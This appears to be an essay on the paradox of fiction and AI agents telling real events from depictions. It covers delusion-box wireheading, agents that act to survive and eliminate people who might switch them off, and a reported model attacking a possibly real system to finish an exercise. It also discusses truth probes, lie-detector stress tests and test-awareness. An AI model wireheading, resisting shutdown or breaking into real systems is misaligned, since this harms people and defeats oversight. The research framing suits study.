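When Mercutio dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, some people in the audience cry, but nobody calls an ambulance. The philosopher Colin Radford found the crying puzzling, because pity seems to require a belief that somebody has suffered. In Radford and Weston's *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), he describes a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister and then admits that he has no sister, at which point his listener stops feeling harrowed. Yet readers pity Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, while knowing that she never existed.

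The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* presents the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

1. People can feel for someone only if they believe that the person exists or existed.
2. Readers and audiences don't believe that fictional characters exist.
3. Readers and audiences feel for fictional characters.

Radford kept the first claim as a condition for feeling something *rationally*, and concluded that tears for Mercutio are incoherent. He thought audiences remember that they are watching a play, since adults don't try to get on the stage and stop the fight, though children at a pantomime sometimes do. He also thought they cry for Mercutio himself, not for real people in similar trouble. He compared the audience to a tennis player who sees a shot heading for the net and jumps a little to lift it over.

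Michael Weston replied that people can consistently feel sad about both fictional characters and real people. Someone who failed to stop a real fight might feel ashamed of their cowardice, but nobody feels ashamed of failing to save Mercutio. He argued that the two kinds of sadness differ because a character is part of a work of art.

Kendall Walton denied the third claim in 1978. In his example, recounted in Futility Closet's *Fiction and Feeling* (2014), a man named Charles watches a film in which green slime comes towards the camera. Charles may shriek, but he never considers leaving the cinema or calling the police. Walton concluded that Charles feels "quasi-fear" rather than real fear, and that it comes from believing that the slime threatens him in a game of make-believe. Similarly, a child whose father plays a monster runs away screaming and then comes straight back for more.

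Noël Carroll objected that people can drop out of a game, but he couldn't choose to be unmoved by *The Exorcist*. Alex Neill defended Walton by pointing out that, on Walton's account, the feelings are real and the only question is whether they count as fear. Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Quasi-Emotions Revisited*, calls Walton's idea one of the most enduring sources of resistance to his work.

Other philosophers reject the first claim and think a vivid thought is enough to produce an emotion. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, discusses the Skywalk, a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. Visitors must believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many still feel dizzy. Gendler introduced the word *alief* for this kind of automatic response, in which a situation triggers an image, a feeling and an urge to act, whatever the person believes. On this view, Charles believes he is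 safe but has an alief that he is in danger.

Philosophers disagree partly about what to call Charles's state, but most accept that his feelings respond to the slime on the screen and that he stays in his seat because he knows it's a film. According to Werner, some philosophers cite this lack of action to argue that emotions about fiction differ in kind from other emotions.

A planner's values have to respond to events that aren't real, as a film viewer's do, and the planner has to judge separately what to do about them. Someone who imagines a car crash and feels afraid may drive more slowly, but shouldn't call an ambulance. That judgement can fail even when the values are normal. One of Schnider's patients packed her suitcase to go and feed a baby who was by then over 30.

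### Agents that control what they see

An artificial agent may have no such judgement. If its goal refers only to its observations, a convincing picture of success counts as success. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*, which sits between the agent and the world:

oₜ = d(oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is the observation the agent would have received from the world at time t, d is a program the agent chooses, and oₜ is the observation the agent actually receives. If d changes nothing, the agent sees the world as it is. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

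| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it receives | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its world | Not consistently, because the box hides the world |

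The argument for the first agent is short. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it, where the highest possible reward is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets full reward if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

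P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that it has one, and it can become that sure by exploring. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments, not rigorous proofs.

An agent that deceives itself can still be dangerous. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to fake its reward, so it can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can change or delete the agent's code. Deletion would end the stream of perfect rewards, so under reasonable conditions the agent acts as if its only purpose were to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use its delusion box, or make one safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, which could include people who might switch it off.

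The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, but only because it wants information. It would have no reason to put out a fire if it could learn more by watching the fire spread.

### Goals about a modelled world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a remedy that would work for ordinary goals, and started with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes from his mental model of the house that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Faked pictures of happy dogs would make that model less accurate, and he wants it to be accurate so that he can look after them.

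Hibbard's agent similarly learns a model of the world, q, from its history of actions and observations, h. It then calculates how good things are from the hidden states of that model, z:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The sum covers every possible sequence of hidden states and weights each by its probability given what the agent has done and seen.

In Hibbard's first example, a hidden switch turns on and off in a regular pattern, which has a 1% chance of being disturbed at each step. The agent scores 1 when its own setting matches the switch and 0 when it doesn't. It can't see the switch, but it can work out the switch's position from two observations, both of which it can also replace with anything it likes. With the real observations, it can match the switch almost every time. If it replaced them, it would miss the disturbances and its expected score would drift towards 0.5, the same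 as guessing, so it leaves them alone.

This protection lasts only while the agent benefits from observing the world. Hibbard acknowledges that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no further reason to observe anything. He also gives two examples but no general proof.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a goal about the state of the world doesn't guarantee protection against *wireheading*, which means tampering with one's own reward. An agent's camera is part of the world too, so a goal such as "my camera shows a rescue" directly rewards self-deception. The paper's guarantee covers only goals about the part of the world beyond the delusion box.

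The remedy also depends on using each observation to update the right model. Hibbard writes that when he watches a film, it updates his model of make-believe worlds and not his model of the real one. He takes this ability for granted, but an AI agent might lack it. Even if the agent doesn't want an illusion, it may send boats to a dry city because a disaster film about a flood updated its model of the real world, or leave flood victims in the water because it treated a live news broadcast as make-believe.

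Hibbard accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that his agents need an accurate model. He points out that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry your hair with it. This is a fair defence of his proposal as a cure for wireheading, but telling fiction from reality remains a separate problem.

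### What people's values refer to

Even if an agent's model is accurate, its goal still has to refer to the right things in that model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult. People value things like trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they don't sense directly but infer from light and sound. These things are therefore *latent variables* in people's models of the world.

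People want what they value to be real. Someone who cares about a stranger's happiness, for example, wants the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. But a person's model of the world can contain things that don't exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what an AI should do for that person.

The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a variable in a person's model corresponds to in the world or in another system's model, and what "corresponds" means. Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but most of the pictures don't show it. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where they notice mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that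 the person objects to news coverage of genocide and prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

Having people rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much, because they can't foresee all the consequences. People's behaviour is also a limited guide to their values, because their choices depend on beliefs that may be wrong and don't show how much they value the happiness of people they can't affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the more general point that many different sets of values fit any given behaviour.

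An AI that used a person's own model of the world might make bad predictions, but a better model might contain nothing that matches what the person cares about. This is a serious problem if the person cares about ghosts, but probably less of one if they care about drowning people. Wentworth thinks that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern in the world. A drowning person and a film of one behave very differently, so a good model should represent them separately, though the developers would still have to attach the goal to the right one.

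### Attaching value to a concept

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests one way to do this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. His plan is for a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns much as a brain does, with one part producing thoughts and another assigning a value to each. He compares it to someone you greatly admire telling you that the moon is awesome. You might then start to love the moon, collect moon-themed trading cards, and strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up.

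Developers would deliberately produce a similar change in an AI. They would first let it learn about the world until it had a concept of human flourishing. Then they would find the internal activations that represent this concept and give them a very high value, perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The AI should then favour plans it expects to lead to human flourishing.

In Byrnes's simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so the thought of a moon poster on a wall has some of the moon's value. If the moon has a value of 10 and the rest of the scene has a value of 0, with equal weights, the thought of the poster has a value of 5. A film of flourishing people might similarly have some value for an AI even if the AI knew it was a film.

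Byrnes suggests finding an AI's concept of human flourishing by having it watch YouTube and recording which activations appear when someone says "human flourishing". He admits that developers could instead find the concept of someone *saying* those words in a YouTube video, and proposes studying when the activations occur and what they connect to. He also considers it particularly important for the AI to conclude that the real world is real and YouTube videos are not. This might require some training in a robot body, which could put careful developers at a disadvantage against their competitors.

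Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to fool itself on purpose. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle is the moon, because they judge that plan by their present values and know that the moon isn't made of paper. A commenter on Byrnes's plan replied that judging by present values can also preserve a mistake. Someone who already thinks the paper circle is the moon will protect it, and will see little benefit in switching to a distant rock that is much harder to protect. The commenter also argued that nobody can value what they can't perceive. Byrnes disagreed, since a person can care about creatures too far away for anyone ever to observe. But the person must be able to represent those creatures to care about them, so an AI with no separate concept of a real rescue couldn't value real rescues in particular.

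Byrnes has many doubts about the plan and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future, but he has no better idea. The concept of human flourishing is a loose collection of associations. These may stop fitting together as the AI learns more, and nobody would control what the AI then decided to care about. The AI might also try to stop people from changing into something that matched the concept less well.

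His later *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* still treats the problem as unsolved. It warns against relying on attempts to read an AI's internals, because a brain-like AI could have millions of concepts to check, and they would keep changing as it learned. The warning also applies to his own suggestion for distinguishing the concept of flourishing from the concept of a video about flourishing.

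### A goal learned only from films

A simple example shows how a goal can end up attached to the wrong concept. Suppose developers train a value function, the part of an agent that scores outcomes, only on films. Every film is a genuine recording. The developers label it 1 if someone in it receives help and 0 if nobody does. The value function could learn either of two rules:

| Situation | "Helping occurs" | "Helping is shown" | In the training data? |
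|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of a real rescue | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A recording in which nobody gets help | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A real rescue that nobody films | 1 | 0 | No |
| A staged film of a rescue | 0 | 1 | No |

Both rules predict every training label perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the data leave the odds between them unchanged. No number of additional recordings of the same kind would change those odds. Which rule the agent learns will depend on something else, such as which is simpler for its network to represent.

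Now suppose the agent can either carry out ten real rescues that nobody films or make a thousand staged films of rescues. If it learned "helping occurs", the rescues score 10 and the films score 0, so it saves ten people. If it learned "helping is shown", the rescues score 0 and the films score 1,000, so it makes the films and saves nobody. The two versions behaved identically throughout training.

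An agent that is unsure which rule its developers meant may also choose the films. Let w be the probability it gives to the rule "helping occurs". The rescues are then worth 10w and the films 1,000(1 − w), which at w = 95% is 9.5 against 50. The agent chooses the rescues only if it is more than about 99% sure of that rule, and with a million films it must be more than 99.999% sure. This calculation assumes that a film under one rule counts for as much as a rescue under the other. Developers who noticed the problem could limit how much films count in total.

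The developers could also add staged films labelled 0. This would rule out "helping is shown", and a few such films might be enough, just as a small share of unambiguous examples changed which motive the trading-voyage models followed. But the agent could still learn "helping is shown in a film that looks genuine". To rule that out, the developers would need staged films that look exactly like real recordings. The agent could not then tell from the picture which label was right, so it would need other evidence, such as who made the film or what happened to the people afterwards.

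### How much doubt should stop an agent

An agent that does value real people may still be unsure whether its actions will affect any. Suppose an action brings a benefit b in any case, and does harm h if its target is real, which has probability p. The action is worth taking only if

b > p × h

If an agent thinks there's a 5% chance that its situation is real, it shouldn't act if the harm would be more than 20 times the benefit. Claude Mythos 5 once gave a 5% chance that the system it was attacking was real, and the benefit was only a solved practice exercise. Breaking into a company's database is surely more than 20 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished. Even at a 1% chance, the limit would be only 100 times the benefit.

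The agent can often do better by checking first. Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 30 and p is 5%. Acting at once has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If a completely reliable check uses up 0.2, checking and then acting only if the target isn't real has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. Asking the people who set the task usually takes little effort, though their answer may be wrong.

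The rule has two weaknesses. First, the agent estimates p itself and may talk itself into a lower number, so a plain instruction to stay within certain limits is still useful. Second, the rule can forbid almost anything if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose an AI helping a crime novelist thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the murder in the plot is a real plan. If it counts a murder as more than a million times as bad as the novelist losing its help with the chapter, it will refuse to help. The agent therefore needs realistic estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to make.

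The calculation also assumes that harm to real people counts against the agent's goal. An agent that had learned the goal "helping is shown" would give that harm no weight unless it appeared on film, so a better estimate of p wouldn't make the agent safer.

### Whether capable models learn the difference anyway

One objection is that no serious developer would train an agent only on films. Large models are also trained on news, film reviews and interviews with actors, and they must distinguish actors from characters to predict these texts well. For example, an actor whose character drowns in one film can promote the next one a year later. So a capable model probably has separate concepts of a rescue and a film of a rescue before anyone gives it a goal. Developers can also state the goal in words. If someone asks a current chatbot how to help flood victims, it is very unlikely to suggest filming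 a staged rescue.

This objection is strong for systems that learn mainly from text. Byrnes grants that language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way, and he attributes this to their having learned by imitating people. He doesn't expect AIs that learn mainly by trial and reward to share this advantage.

But a model can know the difference between two things without having a goal that depends on that difference. The trading-voyage models could recite rules that they no longer followed, and chatbots picked up traits from stories whether or not they believed the stories. If developers reward an agent for tasks in simulated environments, the goal of completing the task and the goal of making it look complete may fit the rewards equally well, just as the two rules fitted the films. A more capable agent would understand the difference better, but it would also be better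 at finding situations where looking successful is easier than succeeding. Greater capability should therefore reduce mistakes about what is real more reliably than it corrects the goal.

### Things worth valuing in stories and simulations

A goal that ignored everything invented would also be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Walton's example of a viewer who dislikes happy endings but gets caught up in a story and seems to want the heroine to escape. According to Walton, this viewer *really* wants it to be make-believe that she suffers a cruel end. An AI that helped write the script would have to care about what happens to her in the story, even though she doesn't exist.

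Stories also affect real people. A film about a rescue might console someone, or teach a viewer how to resuscitate a drowning child. The thousand films in the example could do some good, and enough of them might even save more than ten lives. The first agent would count those lives, while the second would make the films even if nobody watched them.

Some of what happens in a simulation is real. Two people who meet only in an online game can become close friends, even though the dragon they fight is invented. If a simulation contained minds that could suffer, their suffering would be real too, although they had no bodies outside the computer. An agent that correctly believed it was in a simulation could therefore do serious harm if it concluded that nothing there mattered.

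A story is sometimes what a person wants and sometimes only a substitute for it. Someone who cares about ghosts might enjoy a ghost story with a happy ending. But if they want actual ghosts to be happy, an AI that wrote the story and considered their wish fulfilled would make the same mistake as the agent that chose the films.

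## How to test whether a system keeps fiction, depiction and reality apart

An agent can describe the difference between a rescue and a film of a rescue and still pursue the wrong one, so a test has to cover more than what the agent says. Researchers can also examine its internal activations and observe its behavior. Most work on activations uses probes, the simple classifiers that Slocum and colleagues used to check planted beliefs.

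### How a probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through a model and record its activations at one layer, often at the last word. Each statement becomes a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results (written w·h) and adds a constant, b. It then turns the total into a probability that the statement is true:

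p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject. They often report the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for answering "true", so it measures sensitivity but not criterion.

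A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of statements. But the probe may be relying on another difference between the groups, such as how familiar the names were, and the model may never use the information when it answers.

### True, false, fictional and made-up statements

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examined how fictional statements affect a model's judgement of true ones. It tested 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean.

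| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India |
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean |
| Made up | Norminsk is in Jamoates |

The statement about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, is correct in the cartoon, but Dies and colleagues class it as neither true nor false of the real world. A program made up names like Norminsk by imitating the letter patterns of other names.

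Dies and colleagues' method, P-StaT, measures how a model's belief in true statements changes when fictional or made-up ones count as true. In one version, the model read 100 fictional or made-up statements and then had to say whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They counted a *retraction* whenever a model called the true statement true without the 100 statements but not after reading them. The table gives the median share of accepted true statements that the models retracted.

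| Statements before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, only those correct in their story | 17% | 29% |
| Made up, resembling real names | 51% | 49% |
| Made up, resembling fictional names | 53% | 67% |

Unfamiliar inventions therefore changed the models' answers more than familiar fiction did. But these rates may overstate how much the models' beliefs changed. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model could reasonably treat the question about Surat as part of a game with its own facts. The scoring also counts an answer of "neither" as a retraction.

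In the other version, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true. The probe then rejected fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before, fewer than 4% of those about drugs and fewer than 8% of those about words. Only the probe's dividing line moves in this version, while the model's activations for "Surat is in India" stay the same. The low rates therefore show that the line can include fictional statements without excluding many true ones, but they don't show that the model keeps the two apart or that its beliefs are stable when its answers waver.

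### Why a text predictor might represent fictionality

A model trained only to predict text can predict better if it tracks whether the text is fiction, because this affects which words come next. Suppose a passage begins "The mayor closed the door and", and the next word is "wondered" in 5% of novels but only 0.1% of news reports. If a model ignores genre and is trained on equal amounts of both, its best estimate is about 2.5%, which is too low for novels and too high for news. Roland and So compared their two versions of BERT word by word and found that training on novels had particularly improved its predictions about who people are and how they persist through a text.

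This is a reason to represent genre, but not to represent whether an event happened. *Is This Just Fantasy?* found that models internally separate probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events, but most events in realistic novels are probable, so this separation does not distinguish them from real events.

Predicting stories also requires a model to keep facts from different contexts apart. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave small models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a small set of internal directions that controlled which colour the model reported. Directions trained on one kind of context, such as a belief, also worked on others, such as fiction or the past, so the models seem to use much the same mechanism for all these contexts.

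In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the same researchers found that the model stores "blue" in the same form whether the cup is blue or Anna only believes it is, and selects the right colour when asked. This is closer to the later judgement described by the source-monitoring framework than to a stored label of what is real. But the texts always stated which colour was real, so the experiments only show how models follow such statements.

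### Detecting an invented name without acting on it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Google model, Gemma 2-2B, questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Norlandia doesn't exist, but the model made up answers to such questions about 70% of the time. Yet from the fifth of its 26 layers, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones.

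If the model used this signal to decide whether to answer, strengthening it should have produced more refusals. The researchers tested this by adding the probe-like direction to the model's activations as it wrote. When they calculated the direction from the average difference between the two groups of questions, the model made up more answers. A second direction, built from the model's output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", also separated the two groups. Adding it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so the detection signal gave only weak control over whether the model made up answers.

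The researchers then compared this second direction, d, with the direction that most directly produces refusals, r:

cos θ = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

The result is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so a step along d moves the model only 12% as far towards refusal as the same step along r. Turning d by 15 degrees towards r worked better. On a harder set of questions, it raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as a nonexistent treaty. It caused a wrong refusal on only one of 55 questions about real things.

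However, the angle alone doesn't explain the model's behaviour. A small Llama model with a similar angle refused every question about an invented thing, so information about what is real must affect its refusals in some other way.

The probe may also have detected unfamiliarity rather than invention. A related signal separated well-known real things from obscure ones almost perfectly. Even the size of a name's vector before any processing distinguished real from invented names 83% of the time. Sherlock Holmes is invented but very familiar, so a probe trained on names like Norlandia might classify him as real and a small real village as invented.

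### Whether activations reveal more than answers

Researchers often conclude from such results that a model contains information its answers don't reveal. In an extreme case, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

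Most of this information was also in the model's output. The model gives a probability to both "yes" and "no", and the gap between them separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without a probe. The gap was usually larger for valid conclusions, but "yes" was always more probable than "no", even when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger gap, the same for every conclusion, before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt did about as well.

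In a version with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the gap shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also found that adding activations to a detector that already used the model's outputs raised AUC by only 0.002 to 0.060. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was right by at most about three percentage points. It suggests this is because a model has to represent its own decision to refuse or make something up, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world.

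Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for activations in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used 50 labelled questions to calculate a direction in the activations, then used it to choose among possible answers. This method beat choosing the most probable answer by up to 32 percentage points on factual tests, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But a direction calculated from the factual questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA, so the models seem to have no single signal for a correct answer.

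Such results depend heavily on what researchers compare the activations with. The probability a model assigns to a whole written answer also reflects the answer's length and wording, so it is a poor measure of what the model represents as true. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did.

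Activations can still help when a model's answers are uninformative. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) used activations to identify which of several answers a model recognised as correct, even when the model was hiding it. The method was 70% to 87% accurate across eight models, compared with 25% by chance. After researchers removed a model's knowledge of some facts, the method did no better on those facts than on questions the model had never been able to answer. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that activations often gave better estimates of economic statistics than the model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. So activations probably add least when a model is trying to answer and its output probabilities are available.

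### Probes as safeguards

A developer might want to use a probe to stop an agent whenever its activations indicate that a target is real. The probe would only need to trigger a separate program that halts the agent, so the weak control that Galeone and colleagues found matters less here than it would for steering. But the probe has to detect whether the target is real, rather than a feature that usually accompanies real targets.

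von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with models playing characters who hold false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They evaluated eight existing probes for truth or deception on 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the instruction to play the character.

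Further tests reversed some of the usual associations with truth. In one, the instruction was to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer, 13, was in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, was in square ones. Some probes scored the wrong answer higher because it followed the instruction. Every existing probe failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts, including correct answers that broke instructions.

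An agent may also be told that it is in a simulation when the evidence suggests that it isn't. A probe for reality would need training on such cases, and it would be worth using only if it did better on them than the agent's output probabilities. A probe that works on one model may not work on another. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared five networks that differed only in their random starting values. All five drew the same distinction, but when Tuomi translated it into words, the words were almost entirely different for each network.

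### Separating belief from fact

A test that looks only at a model's answers can check whether the model keeps what someone believes apart from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions, to test this. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, even if X is false.

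*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025) reports how well 24 models recognized a person's stated beliefs. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models did much better on other people's false beliefs (95%) than on the user's own (62.6%). This error is roughly the reverse of repeating fan fiction as fact, because the facts override a belief stated in the text.

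The models may mostly have misunderstood the task. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the task with ten models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, but with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower for true claims. For ordinary verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could often identify the belief but answered a question about the claim instead.

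The correct answer in this task is always yes, so it measures hits but not false alarms. Nguyen and Salim showed that the order of the options didn't explain the failures, but part of their instruction's effect might have been to make models more likely to say yes. Questions about beliefs the user never expressed would show whether the instruction did this. The models they tested were also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

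### A proposed test battery

A more complete test would combine the strengths of these experiments. The design described here is a proposal, not an existing benchmark.

The test uses short descriptions of events, such as a warehouse fire. Researchers present each description in five frames: a news report, a novel, a game, a simulation and a direct observation through a camera. In every frame, half of the events really happened, and the model gets enough evidence to work out which. The novel may have an author's note about the real fire behind it. A player may interrupt a game to report a fire at home, and a simulated exercise may include a real machine that belongs to an outsider. The camera may point at a fire or at a screen showing one.

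| Part of the battery | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| The same event in every frame | News and novels usually differ in subject and style |
| Real and unreal events in every frame | The frame alone gives away the answer |
| Familiar and unfamiliar names, both real and invented | Familiarity passes for reality |
| Separate questions about the text and the world | The model answers the wrong question |
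| Separate scores for sensitivity and criterion | A habit of answering "real" passes for skill |
| Tests in context, after training and after a delay | The model rereads a label that it never stored |
| Actions as well as answers | The model states a distinction but doesn't act on it |
| Conflicting signs | One obvious cue is enough |
| Different convenient answers | Pressure to finish passes for inability to read evidence |
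| Real consequences in some trials | A model that suspects a test assumes nothing is real |

A test of names can start with the 146 items in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which are real, fictional and newly made-up people, AIs, companies, places and objects. They include Marie Curie, Sherlock Holmes and some lesser-known fictional characters. The researchers removed the few items their model couldn't already classify, which makes sense for measuring how an intervention changes a model's beliefs. Removing them from this battery would inflate the score, so the difficult items should stay.

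*Scoring.* Suppose a model produces these results in two of the frames:

| Frame | Real events called real | Unreal events called real | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Game | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The model uses the evidence about equally well in both frames but needs much more of it in a game. With 100 real and 100 unreal events per frame, each d' has a margin of error of 0.4 to 0.5, so the small difference between them could be due to chance. Researchers should also record the probabilities of both answers, because a model that always answers "yes", like Qwen3-0.6B, gives no usable d' from its answers alone.

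Researchers can test at several points in time to see whether the distinction lasts. One copy of the model answers with the text in its context, and again after unrelated work or after a summary has replaced the text. Researchers train another copy on the documents, with equal numbers from each frame, and test it without the documents in its context. They then train it on unrelated text and test it again. People can take a similar test immediately after reading and again two weeks later, since stories sometimes become more persuasive with time.

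*Actions.* An agent that receives a report of a fire can alert the fire service, ignore the report or check it first. The consequences of each mistake must be equally serious in every frame, because a sensible agent needs less evidence for a minor precaution than for a dangerous act. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Without one, researchers can't tell whether it continued because it misjudged the situation or because it had no other option.

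*Conflicting signs.* Researchers can vary several signs independently, such as a genuine security certificate, an implausibly fast reply and a date later than the model expects. They can then estimate how much weight the model gives to each:

ln(odds of answering "real") = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it isn't. The date should have a weight near zero. Testing each sign alone on a fresh copy of the model would show whether the model can interpret it at all.

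To test whether convenience affects an agent's judgment, researchers can present the same evidence in three versions of a task. In one version, the agent can continue only if the system is simulated. In another, it can continue only if the system is real, and in the third it can continue either way. If only the agent's threshold (c) changes between versions, convenience is shifting that threshold. If its sensitivity (d') also falls, the agent is also using the evidence less well.

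The hardest confound to remove is the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In most experiments the "real" server is fake too, so a model that dismisses it as part of a test is marked wrong for a correct judgment. For questions about facts, researchers can use events from after the model's training ended, which are real even if the model is being tested. For actions, some trials can have small real consequences, such as deleting a consenting volunteer's file. Simulated trials should look the same except for the evidence that the test is about. A model that guesses it is in a test then can't infer from that alone whether its actions have real effects.

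Researchers should still measure whether the model suspects it is being tested, but in separate runs, because asking may create the suspicion. They could also insert "I am being tested" or "I am not being tested" into the model's reasoning and see whether its actions change. The real consequences have to stay small, so the battery can't directly measure what an agent would do when a mistake could kill someone.
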